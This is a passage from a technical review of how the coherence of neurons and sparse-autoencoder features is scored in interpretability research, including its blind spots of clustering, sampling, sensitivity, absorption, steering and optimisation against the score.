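Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, define separate scores for coherence and for multiple meanings. They work with image classifiers, and embed the image patches that activate a neuron most. Their "clarity" is the plain average cosine over all pairs. For "polysemanticity", they divide the patches into h clusters, add up the vectors in each cluster to get c₁ to cₕ, and compute

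$$I_{\text{poly}} = 1 - I_{\text{clarity}}\left(\{c_1, \dots, c_h\}\right)$$

The number of clusters is always two, so the polysemanticity score is 1 minus the cosine between the two clusters' sums. In the five-five split, the dot product of the sums is 25 × 0.1 = 2.5, and each sum has a squared length of 5 + 20 × 0.7 = 19. The cosine is therefore 2.5/19 ≈ 0.13, and the score is 0.87.

| Ten windows | Clarity | Polysemanticity |
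|---|---|---|
| One narrow meaning, cut into two fives | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| One broad meaning, cut into two fives | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Two meanings, five and five | 0.37 | 0.87 |
| Two meanings, nine and one | 0.58 | 0.88 |

The two features with a clarity of 0.37 now have very different scores. But the score doesn't measure how common the second meaning is, and a single stray window produces as high a value as an even split. The score also depends on where the algorithm divides the windows. Splitting one window off the broad feature, instead of five, raises its score from 0.25 to 0.44. Reports of the score should therefore include cluster sizes.

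Fixing the number of clusters at two can also hide a rare meaning. Take the feature with 98 windows for one meaning and two for another, and suppose the 98 fall into two equal subthemes, with cosines of 0.75 within a subtheme and 0.65 between them. K-means minimises the total squared distance from windows to their centroids, and separating the subthemes reduces that distance more than isolating the two odd windows does. Three clusters would be enough to isolate the odd windows too. With two clusters, the polysemanticity score is 0.14, whereas it would have been 0.87 if k-means had split the odd windows from the other 98.

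Dreyer and colleagues tested the polysemanticity score on Mechanical Turk. Participants saw the 20 patches that activated a neuron most and said whether they saw one theme, two, three or more, or none. The score matched their answers better than clarity did, and better than the rise in clarity after clustering, another measure of polysemanticity. Across their studies, Dreyer and colleagues report correlations above 0.74 between computed scores and human perception.

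Each task also included a control grid showing either one clear neuron or a mixture of two clear neurons. Dreyer and colleagues dropped results with less than 72% accuracy on these grids, leaving 85 of 108 results. This reasonably removes careless answers, but it also selects people who are good at noticing the two-cluster pattern that the formula detects, which probably increased the agreement between the formula and the participants.

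Another of their studies supports using centroids. They showed participants two sets of ten patches from one neuron and a third set from another neuron, and asked them to find the odd set. Participants were right 85.6% of the time. Matching the two sets with the most similar centroids gave the right answer more than 97% of the time.

Their training experiments show that clarity and polysemanticity can rise together. They trained four network designs either to tell animals from objects or to name the class, which is harder. In three of the four, the harder task raised both averages. For ResNet34, clarity went from 37% to 44% and polysemanticity from 85% to 92%. Someone who tracked only the average similarity would have concluded that these neurons had become more monosemantic.

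### Clustering by what activates the neuron

Windows can also cluster by something the feature doesn't respond to, because a text embedding represents the whole passage. Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, avoids a separate embedding model. The method takes the vector h that enters a neuron's layer at the activating token and multiplies it, entry by entry, by the neuron's input weights w:

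$$e = h \odot w$$

The entries of e add up to the neuron's input, apart from any constant offset, so e records how much each dimension contributed to it. Dimensions with zero weight drop out. Here are three tokens for a neuron with weights (1, 0.5, 0):

| Token | Vector h | Neuron embedding e | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | (3, 0, 4) | (3, 0, 0) | 3 |
| Q | (3, 0, −4) | (3, 0, 0) | 3 |
| R | (0, 6, 4) | (0, 3, 0) | 3 |

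The original vectors of P and Q have a cosine of −0.28 and those of P and R have a cosine of 0.44, so P looks closer to R. In the neuron embeddings, P is closer to Q. P and Q have a cosine of 1 because they activate the neuron in the same way, while P and R have a cosine of 0 because they activate it through different dimensions.

Foote applied this to GPT-2 small. For each neuron, the method collected up to 100 passages that activated it to at least 75% of its maximum, then clustered them hierarchically with a distance threshold of 0.5. One neuron had a common behaviour and a rare one, in a ratio of almost 50 to 1, so a person could read dozens of its passages without seeing the rare one. The method can't find a second meaning whose passages all fall below 75% of the maximum, and activation weighting also suppresses such meanings.

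Clustering neuron embeddings instead of the unmultiplied vectors reduced the median distance within clusters from 0.31 to 0.21 and raised the median distance between clusters from 0.63 to 0.73. Tighter clusters aren't necessarily more accurate, and Foote's evidence that they contained fewer errors is anecdotal.

Another weakness is that rotating the coordinates used to write the layer's vectors changes the entry-by-entry product, even though every activation stays the same. Rotating the first and third coordinates above by 45 degrees, for example, lowers the cosine between the neuron embeddings of P and Q from 1 to −0.28. The method works best if individual coordinates mean something, which may not be true of a language model's internal vectors.

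For an SAE feature, the encoder weights take the place of w. Foote tried this on a toy network trained on handwritten digits and added the distance between neuron embeddings to the SAE's training loss. The typical feature's mean distance fell from 0.21 to 0.08. But the typical feature fired on 32 test images instead of 7, and replacing the network's activity with the SAE's reconstruction lowered accuracy by 4.6 percentage points instead of 1.5. Since training minimised the distance directly, the lower distance is weak evidence that the features became more monosemantic.

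Neuron embeddings are probably most useful alongside text embeddings. If a feature's windows form two clusters in the text embeddings but only one in the neuron embeddings, the split may be unrelated to what activates the feature. Foote also suggests combining the vectors of several tokens in proportion to their activation, which would make the method similar to activation-weighted pooling.

### Clustering explanations

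*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) clusters descriptions of the text instead of the text itself. GPT-4o writes several explanations of a neuron from the passages that activate it most strongly, then splits them into sentences that each state one condition for firing. An embedding model turns the sentences into vectors, and the clustering algorithm HDBSCAN groups them, with a minimum cluster size of two. HDBSCAN finds dense regions and can leave out isolated points, so it doesn't need a fixed number of clusters. The sentence nearest each cluster's centroid becomes that cluster's explanation, which GPT-4o then revises up to five times to better predict the neuron's activations.

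Embedding a language model's explanations of the passages, instead of the passages themselves, could help with features for grammar or punctuation. Passages that open with a code comment may have little else in common, but two explanations along the lines of "fires at the start of a comment" are nearly identical. However, the measure would again depend on the language model's explanations, including its mistakes.

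Liu and colleagues studied 200 frequently active neurons in each of four layers of three models. They found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 clusters per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, but only 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. Revision raised the correlation between predicted and real activations by 0.05 to 0.10. That comparison used the same clusters with and without revision, so it doesn't test whether the clusters are right.

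The worked example gives reason for caution about the counts. One Llama neuron ended up with six explanations, all about programming. One is about faulty code, another is about incomplete code, and two more are about the start of comments, so a reader might well count fewer than six meanings. Another mentions misplaced or empty double curly brackets. The pipeline appears to mark the activating tokens with these brackets, so this "meaning" is probably an artefact of the markup. None of the six mentions calculation, although one of the three original explanations was only about calculation.

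### Too few windows, and the wrong kind of cluster

No clustering method can find a meaning that is missing from the sample. Ten windows may be enough to estimate an average, but they are far too few to rule out a rare meaning. If a second meaning accounts for 5% of a feature's firings, ten randomly chosen windows contain no example of it 60% of the time and fewer than two examples 91% of the time. With a hundred windows, the chance of fewer than two is about 4%.

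With few windows, the algorithm can also find groups in noise, because it searches for the division that makes the clusters look most different. A simple safeguard is to find the centroids using half of the windows, assign each window in the other half to its nearest centroid, and compute the polysemanticity score on that second half only, where a division that arose by chance will mostly disappear.

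Real clusters can still reflect where the text came from rather than different meanings of the feature. Suppose a feature fires on "however", and half of its windows come from news reports and half from a programming forum. The text embeddings might form the same five-five pattern as a feature with two meanings. Clustering random windows from the same two sources would show whether the sources separate regardless of the feature. But a feature could also have one meaning in news and another on the forum, as neuron 221 in BERT seemed to have in different datasets, so someone still has to read a few windows from each cluster.

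*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) gives a language model explicit rules for this kind of reading. The model receives ten strong activations of a feature and classifies the best common explanation as a concept or a surface pattern, such as a fixed phrase, boilerplate or markup. The rules exclude general topic similarity and coherence that comes from a single document. They would suit individual clusters well, but they are less strict about multiple meanings when applied to a whole feature, because a concept only has to fit six of the ten examples. The other four could share a second meaning and the feature would still pass.

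Researchers can test a clustering method on text before relying on it by adapting the control grids in the SemanticLens study. They mix text windows from two features with clear, different meanings, in proportions such as 5:5, 9:1 and 49:1, and record how often the method recovers the two groups. They also run the method on windows from one broad feature to see how often it reports a division that isn't there.

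### Averages over a whole dictionary

Averaging can hide polysemantic features within a dictionary, too. A plain mean over features gives each one the same weight, although a few account for much of the activity. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, argue that features should form a set of "atomic interpretable units", ideally with one concept per feature and one feature per concept. They measure a feature's importance on an input by its dominance, which is its share of the total activation:

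$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}$$

If three features are active at 6, 3 and 1, their dominances are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Zhang and Wang rank features by average dominance and test samples of features from each quarter of the ranking. One language model writes an explanation of a feature, and another uses it to put three passages with low, medium and high activation in order. The score is the share of perfect orderings, and guessing would score 17%.

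The three levels address a problem with checking only whether a feature fires. Suppose a feature fires about once in 10,000 tokens, sometimes on Socrates and sometimes on Los Angeles. A random test set will probably contain neither, so an explanation that mentions only Socrates can get a perfect score by predicting that the feature never fires.

Across more than 600 SAEs, the most dominant quarter of features scored 61.8% and the rest 64.1%. The dominant features scored lower in 65% of the SAEs. The gap was larger in some designs and not significant in two others. In BatchTopK, for example, the most dominant quarter scored 61.5% and the least dominant 69.9%. The gap remained when Zhang and Wang compared features that fire equally often.

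A gap of 2.3 points is small, and ordering passages by strength is an indirect test of monosemanticity. A feature with one meaning would score badly if its activations were erratic, and one with two meanings could score well if its explanation named both. More direct evidence comes from 210 SAEs trained on synthetic data with known concepts, where dominant features were also less likely to fire within a single concept. An embedding score could also be reported as an average for each quarter of the ranking. The average for the dominant features matters most to anyone using the SAE to explain what the subject model is doing.

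Zhang and Wang also found the reverse problem, in which several features share one meaning. They counted two features as redundant if their decoder directions had a cosine of at least 0.7. In the median SAE, the most dominant quarter of features had 1.64 times its proportional share of redundant connections.

In one SAE for Pythia-160M, the directions of a feature for "the" and a feature for possessives such as "whose" had a cosine similarity of 0.74. The features fired 316 and 57 times, but only seven times together. When Zhang and Wang added either direction to the subject model's activity where neither feature was active, the same target word usually became more likely. The two features therefore have similar effects in different contexts, which Zhang and Wang call feature sharding. Sharding can raise coherence scores because each feature fires on a narrower range of text. Clustering the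 windows of one feature at a time can't detect sharding, so a check for redundancy must also compare the decoder directions of different features.

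## What similar activating text does not show

A feature with one clear function gets a low similarity score if its windows have unrelated subjects. A feature can also score high because its windows share a source, a layout or a single word rather than an idea. Even an accurate score covers only text that activates the feature, so it doesn't show whether the feature stays inactive on similar text or what the feature does afterwards inside the subject model.

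### One function, unrelated windows

Here is an invented feature that fires on semicolons between complete sentences:

- "the harbour froze in January*;* no ferry ran until March"
- "she never replied*;* he wrote again anyway"
- "zinc binds to the enzyme*;* copper blocks it"

A person sees at once what activates a semicolon feature, but its top-activating passages may have nothing else in common. With plain averaging of token vectors, their average cosine similarity might be 0.07, against a baseline of 0.06. Weighting the tokens by activation reveals the pattern because it reduces each passage to the embedding model's vector for the semicolon. The average might then be 0.50, against 0.20 when the same weights fall on random tokens. A feature for a word used across topics, such as "however", should show the same contrast between the two scores.

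Activation weighting helps less with syntactic features. If a feature fires on the verb of a relative clause, the words it fires on differ and their shared part of speech barely raises the cosine similarity, so both scores stay near the baseline. Clustering by what activates the feature, as in Foote's neuron embeddings, might reveal that the feature has a single function, and so might giving the marked passages to a language model.

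Position is easier to check. If a feature fires on the first word of every document, its windows and firing words are both arbitrary, but a researcher who records each peak's position in the document will see the pattern before embedding anything.

### Similar windows for another reason

*Beyond Token Scale* gives an example of the opposite error. One feature fires on "wait" where a text abandons a plan and tries another, but also on "wait" in text that involves no reasoning. If the scanned corpus consists mostly of worked solutions to problems, the windows will look alike and "backtracking" will seem like the obvious label.

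Near-zero entropy over firing tokens hints that the similarity comes from a shared word, and a stricter baseline can settle whether it does. Suppose the feature's windows have an average similarity of 0.58 and random windows average 0.06, but random windows that contain "wait" average 0.57. The similarity then comes almost entirely from the word. The feature does have one meaning, as the high score suggests, but its label is wrong. The same comparison works for source and format. If a feature's top windows are all football league tables, the baseline windows should be league tables too.

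SAEs trained on single tokens often seem to depend on surface cues. *Beyond Token Scale* removed cues such as "wait" from its test text and found that SAEs of two token-level designs then recognised less than 5% of the backtracking, while an SAE trained on activity averaged over whole passages recognised 66%. The paper also applied its test for concepts, which excludes surface patterns, to 1,000 random features from each dictionary. In a token-level dictionary, 17.2% of the features passed, compared with 34.8% in the passage-level one. The features that failed include dead features and features with no pattern, as well as surface features.

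### Text on which the feature fails to fire

A feature's top-activating windows can't show how often it fails to fire on similar text. Twenty similar passages about watermelons could come from a feature that also fires on the next thousand such passages, or from one that fires on hardly any of them. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) uses four steps to measure how often a feature fires on text similar to its top-activating examples.

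1. Collect 15 activating passages from 2 million tokens of text. Ten are the strongest, and five come from a random draw that favours high activations. Each passage runs from ten tokens before the firing token to ten after it.
2. Show the passages to the language model GPT-4.1-mini and ask for ten new texts with the same property.
3. Run the new texts through the subject model and the SAE.
4. Take the share of new texts on which the feature fires. This share is the feature's sensitivity.

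The prompt contains no written explanation of the feature. In early trials, adding one made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because the explanations were often too general.

Most features did well in a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. But of 1,347 features with an explanation-based interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on no more than half of their new texts and 23 on no more than a fifth. Tian and colleagues call this "many", though these are 6% and 2% of the 1,347. Each feature also had only ten new texts. A feature that fires on 80% of similar text would fire on five or fewer of ten texts about 3% of the time, so chance may explain some of the 82, but it can't plausibly explain the 23.

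To check whether the new texts were just bad imitations, human annotators compared 62 that had failed to activate a feature with genuine activating passages. They rated 79% of the failed texts "indistinguishable" from genuine passages, close to the 83% for genuine passages they judged without knowing the source. Some features may still respond to a narrower property than the annotators noticed. Even then, the feature's label is unreliable, because the feature doesn't fire on text that fits it.

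Sensitivity falls as dictionaries get wider. It averaged 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million, and the same trend appeared in smaller experiments on seven SAE designs. Tian and colleagues excluded from these averages any feature that had too few activating passages or often stopped firing once the passages were cut to 21 tokens, which removed 51% of the features at the smaller width and 79% at the larger.

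Sensitivity also rose when more features were active per token, but in Pach and colleagues' image experiments, coherence rose when fewer were active. If both patterns hold for the same SAEs, choosing the one with the highest average similarity tends to select features that more often fail to activate on relevant inputs.

### Absorption and splitting

One known cause of missed cases is feature absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some of the text the general one should cover. Tian and colleagues give the example of a "math" feature that does not activate on algebra because an "algebra" feature activates instead.

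This happens because of the sparsity penalty. Let m be a direction for maths in general and a a direction for what is special to algebra, with both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. Suppose the subject model's vector on algebra text is m + a. Two features pointing along m and a can rebuild it with an activation of 1 each, for a penalty of 2. A single feature pointing along m + a can rebuild it equally well for a penalty of √2 ≈ 1.41. Because that penalty is lower, training tends to stop the maths feature from firing on algebra text. The maths feature still fires on geometry, and a reader can't tell from its windows that algebra is missing.

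Absorption can even raise the similarity score. Suppose the maths feature originally has ten windows about algebra and ten about geometry, with a cosine of 0.6 for pairs on the same branch and 0.4 for pairs across branches. The 20 windows average

$$\frac{90 \times 0.6 + 100 \times 0.4}{190} \approx 0.49$$

After absorption, only the geometry windows remain and the average rises to 0.60. The feature scores higher because it no longer activates on half of its subject.

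Feature splitting is a related effect of dictionary width. A larger dictionary may split a smaller one's single maths feature into separate features for algebra and geometry. Each would score 0.60 in this example, although together they cover exactly the same text as the maths feature. Researchers sometimes want finer features, but the higher score doesn't show that the maths feature was mixing unrelated meanings.

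### What the feature does in the subject model

The similarity score does not use the decoder. If two features fire on the same tokens with the same strength, they get the same score, even if one makes the word "not" more likely and the other makes it less likely.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, infer a feature's function from weights alone, without running any text. For each token v in the vocabulary, the subject model has an input vector eᵥ and an output vector uᵥ, which it uses to score v as the next token. Liu and Deng compare these with the two halves of the feature:

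$$\text{in}_i(v) = W^{enc}_i \cdot e_v \qquad \text{out}_i(v) = \mathrm{norm}\left(W^{dec}_i\right) \cdot u_v$$

Here norm is the rescaling the model applies before computing its output. A high value of the first suggests that v activates the feature, while a high value of the second suggests that the feature makes v more likely to come next.

They then measure how similar the top-ranked tokens are, which is close to the embedding measure but applies to single tokens instead of passages. They use three scores:

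- the similarity in spelling of the top ten tokens, from the number of single-character edits that turn one into another
- the cosine similarity between the subject model's own vectors for those ten tokens
- the entropy over the top 100 tokens, which is low if a few tokens dominate

A feature counts as "semantic" if it passes a cut-off on all three scores. On the output side, an average of 24% of features per layer passed in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B. These shares depend on the cut-offs, which Liu and Deng set at the median of a layer two thirds of the way through the model. At most half of the features in that layer could pass, and one in eight would if the three scores were independent. Failing also does not make a feature meaningless. A feature for sarcasm would probably fail because no small set of tokens expresses sarcasm.

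Liu and Deng tested whether the weights predict real effects by setting semantic features to zero on the text that activated them most and measuring the change in the score of each feature's top token. The median change ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 across layers, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for other features with directions of similar length.

One semantic feature in Gemma 2 9B promotes "your" and its equivalents in several other languages. It presumably fires wherever "your" is likely to come next, which could be in a recipe, an advertisement or a software manual. Its windows would then have little in common, so it could score near the baseline despite its very specific function.

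This problem may grow with depth. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of features that passed on the output side rose from almost zero in the first layers to over 50% in the last. The share that passed on the input side started high but was negligible after the first third of the model. Activating text may therefore be a poorer guide to how a late feature affects the model's output than to what an early feature responds to.

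Other features affect which tokens the model attends to. Each attention head compares a token's "query" with the "keys" of earlier tokens to determine how much information to take from each. Liu and Deng project feature directions into the queries and keys of the next layer and compute how strongly each feature would attend to every other. They call a feature a query specialist if, in at least one head, more than 95% of this simulated attention goes to ten features. Removing a query specialist changed the real attention pattern a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing a matched feature without that role. The ratios are so large partly because the matched features had very small effects, but they show that a feature can have a precise role that no list of words would describe.

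### Steering and the limits of a label

Steering tests a feature's effect by forcing it. While the subject model writes, the researcher adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's vector h at every token:

$$h' = h + c\,\frac{W^{dec}_i}{\|W^{dec}_i\|}$$

A common way to confirm a feature's label is to steer with one typical value of the coefficient c and see whether the output fits the label. A positive c amplifies the feature and a negative c suppresses it. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, tried a range of values and found that some features have different effects at different strengths.

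Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's clearest case is a feature of Gemma 2 2B, which they labeled "AI self-disclaimer plus human-comparison" based on its top-activating text. They asked the model introspective questions, such as what fascinates it, and collected 36 answers at each steering strength. Without steering, 97% of the answers contained a disclaimer about being an AI, and 6% used a collective "we". At a strength of c = −200, about a quarter of the typical length of the model's vectors at that layer, 61% contained a disclaimer and 100% used the collective "we", and the text remained fluent. They conclude that the label describes what the feature does in its normal range of activation, rather than everything its direction controls.

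The numbers support a weaker version of this conclusion. Suppressing a disclaimer feature should reduce disclaimers, so this part of the result is consistent with the label. The model may default to the collective voice when the feature is weak. Every answer used "we" and 61% still had a disclaimer, so most answers had both.

The effect of one Qwen3 1.7B feature contradicts its label more directly. Its top passages typically begin "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions, but...", so they would probably score very high on similarity. Amplifying the feature to c = +500 reduced disclaimers from 88% to 34% and produced a contemplative, philosophical voice. However, only 12 of the 96 steered answers were free of heavy repetition, compared with 89 without steering. A screen of the 50 top-ranked Qwen features found no other coherent switch, so it is unclear how common such features are.

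Some effects appear only when several features change together. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found three Qwen features that they could suppress one at a time without spoiling recipes or repair instructions. When they suppressed all three at the same coefficient, 7 of 72 answers contained meaningless placeholder codes in place of content. Five other sets of three features, matched for the size of the disturbance, produced no such codes in 360 answers, though they damaged the text in other ways. A score computed for one feature at a time can't reveal an effect like this.

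### Are coherent features more important?

Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, compare causal importance with coherence directly, though on a small scale. They estimate a feature's importance by multiplying its activation by the gradient of a loss L, which measures how much the model's output distribution changes:

$$A_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left|f_i(x)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial f_i}\right|\right]$$

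A small language model rated the coherence of 40 features from a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B on a scale of 1 to 5. Twenty had the highest importance values in the dictionary, and the other 20 were controls. The important features averaged 0.15 points lower than the controls.

Sarkar and Deka report no significance test for this gap. If the ratings in each group had a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.32, twice the gap. The comparison gives no sign that coherent features matter more, but it was too imprecise to detect a modest link in either direction.

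In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compare whole dictionaries instead of single features. They trained 90 SAEs, covering five designs and six sparsity levels on each of three subject models. Their interpretability score is a form of detection, not an embedding score.

For usefulness, they steered the subject model with features from each SAE. A language model rated the output from 0 to 2 on whether it expressed the concept (C), followed the instruction (I) and was fluent (F). The steering score is the harmonic mean:

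$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a zero on any of the three gives 0.

Across the 90 SAEs, Kendall's tau-b between the interpretability and steering rankings was 0.30, with a 95% interval of 0.16 to 0.42. Tau-b measures how closely two rankings agree, from −1 if every pair of SAEs is in the opposite order to 1 if every pair is in the same order. Ignoring ties, a value of 0.30 means the more interpretable SAE of a pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time.

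The link was stronger in sparse SAEs. Tau was 0.54 for those with about 50 active features per token, but slightly negative for those with about 520 or 820. Each group contains only 15 SAEs, and only the 0.54 was clearly different from zero. Still, many SAEs in use have nearer to 50 active features per token, such as Paulo and Belrose's with 32, so the overall figure may understate the link for them.

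Wang and colleagues also report that the link between interpretability and steering disappears once they select the features best suited to steering. They base this on a tau of −0.07 between interpretability and the percentage gain in steering score from selection, not the steering score after selection. An SAE that already steers well has less room for a large percentage gain, so the result doesn't show that interpretability is irrelevant among the best steering features.

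Embedding scores could be more or less strongly linked to steering than detection scores are, because the two correlated only moderately in Paulo and Belrose's tests.

### The score as a target

These omissions do the most damage when someone optimises the score. Suppose a researcher adds the weighted similarity S_w to an SAE's training objective, with each window's activation as its weight. The effect of a small change in the weight of window k is

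$$\frac{\partial S_w}{\partial w_k} = \frac{2\sum_{j \neq k} w_j\,(s_{kj} - S_w)}{\sum_{i \neq j} w_i w_j}$$

This is negative for any window whose weighted average similarity to the others is below the feature's current score. Training would therefore lower the activation on that window, whether it shows a second meaning or only an unusual example of the first. In the earlier example with activations of 10, 8 and 2, the score was 0.61. Lowering the weakest activation to 1 raises the score to 0.69, and lowering it to 0 raises the score to 0.80.

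Raising the firing threshold has the same effect. In an earlier example, 20 strong windows resembled one another and 980 weak ones didn't. A threshold that excludes the weak windows raises the weighted score from 0.13 to 0.60 and leaves the feature firing on 2% of the text it fired on before. The score rises by the same amount whether the weak windows were noise, in which case the feature has improved, or milder cases of the same concept, in which case it has become less sensitive.

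The usual reconstruction error only partly prevents features from becoming too narrow, because other features can activate on the text that the first one stops activating on. This causes more splitting, and each narrow feature scores well. A second embedding model doesn't solve the problem either, because the text windows that activate a narrow feature really are similar.

Ranking dictionaries by average similarity carries a milder form of the same risk. No one is training against the score, but the top-ranked dictionary may still be the one with the narrowest features. A wider dictionary may also add many features that hardly affect the output. When Sarkar and Deka compared dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B that differed 64-fold in width, the widest had 15.6 times as many features that fired as the narrowest, but only 4.35 times as many above a fixed threshold of causal importance. That contrast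 depends on the threshold. At one tenth of that threshold, the number of important features grew 21-fold, and the result failed a robustness criterion Sarkar and Deka had set in advance.

A fairer ranking would report each feature's sensitivity alongside the similarity of its activating text. Checking decoder directions for redundancy can't replace measuring sensitivity, because the two were almost uncorrelated in the million-feature dictionary that Tian and colleagues studied. The correlation between a feature's sensitivity and the similarity of its decoder direction to the closest other feature's was 0.06.

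### The case for an incomplete filter

A defender of the score could argue that a fast first filter doesn't need to measure everything, because slower tests can examine the features it shortlists. For each feature, the sensitivity test makes one request to a language model and runs ten short texts through the subject model. That would be a large job for 12 million features but manageable for a shortlist of 1,000. If the shortlist resembled the highly interpretable features in Tian and colleagues' study, about 60 of the 1,000 would fire on half or less of similar text, and the sensitivity test would find most of them.

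This reply is persuasive for someone who wants good examples, but much less so for someone who wants every feature that influences a behaviour. If coherence and causal importance are unrelated, keeping only the most coherent tenth of a dictionary discards 90% of the important features. That search should start by measuring causal effect and use similarity only to decide which of the remaining features to read first.

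Researchers can also read a random sample of the rejected features to estimate how many have one clear function. At a minute each, 100 features take less than two hours. If 20 of them have one clear function, then probably between 13% and 29% of all the rejected features do too. A list of the tokens and positions on which those 20 fire would show whether the filter is mostly losing features for punctuation, grammar or something else.
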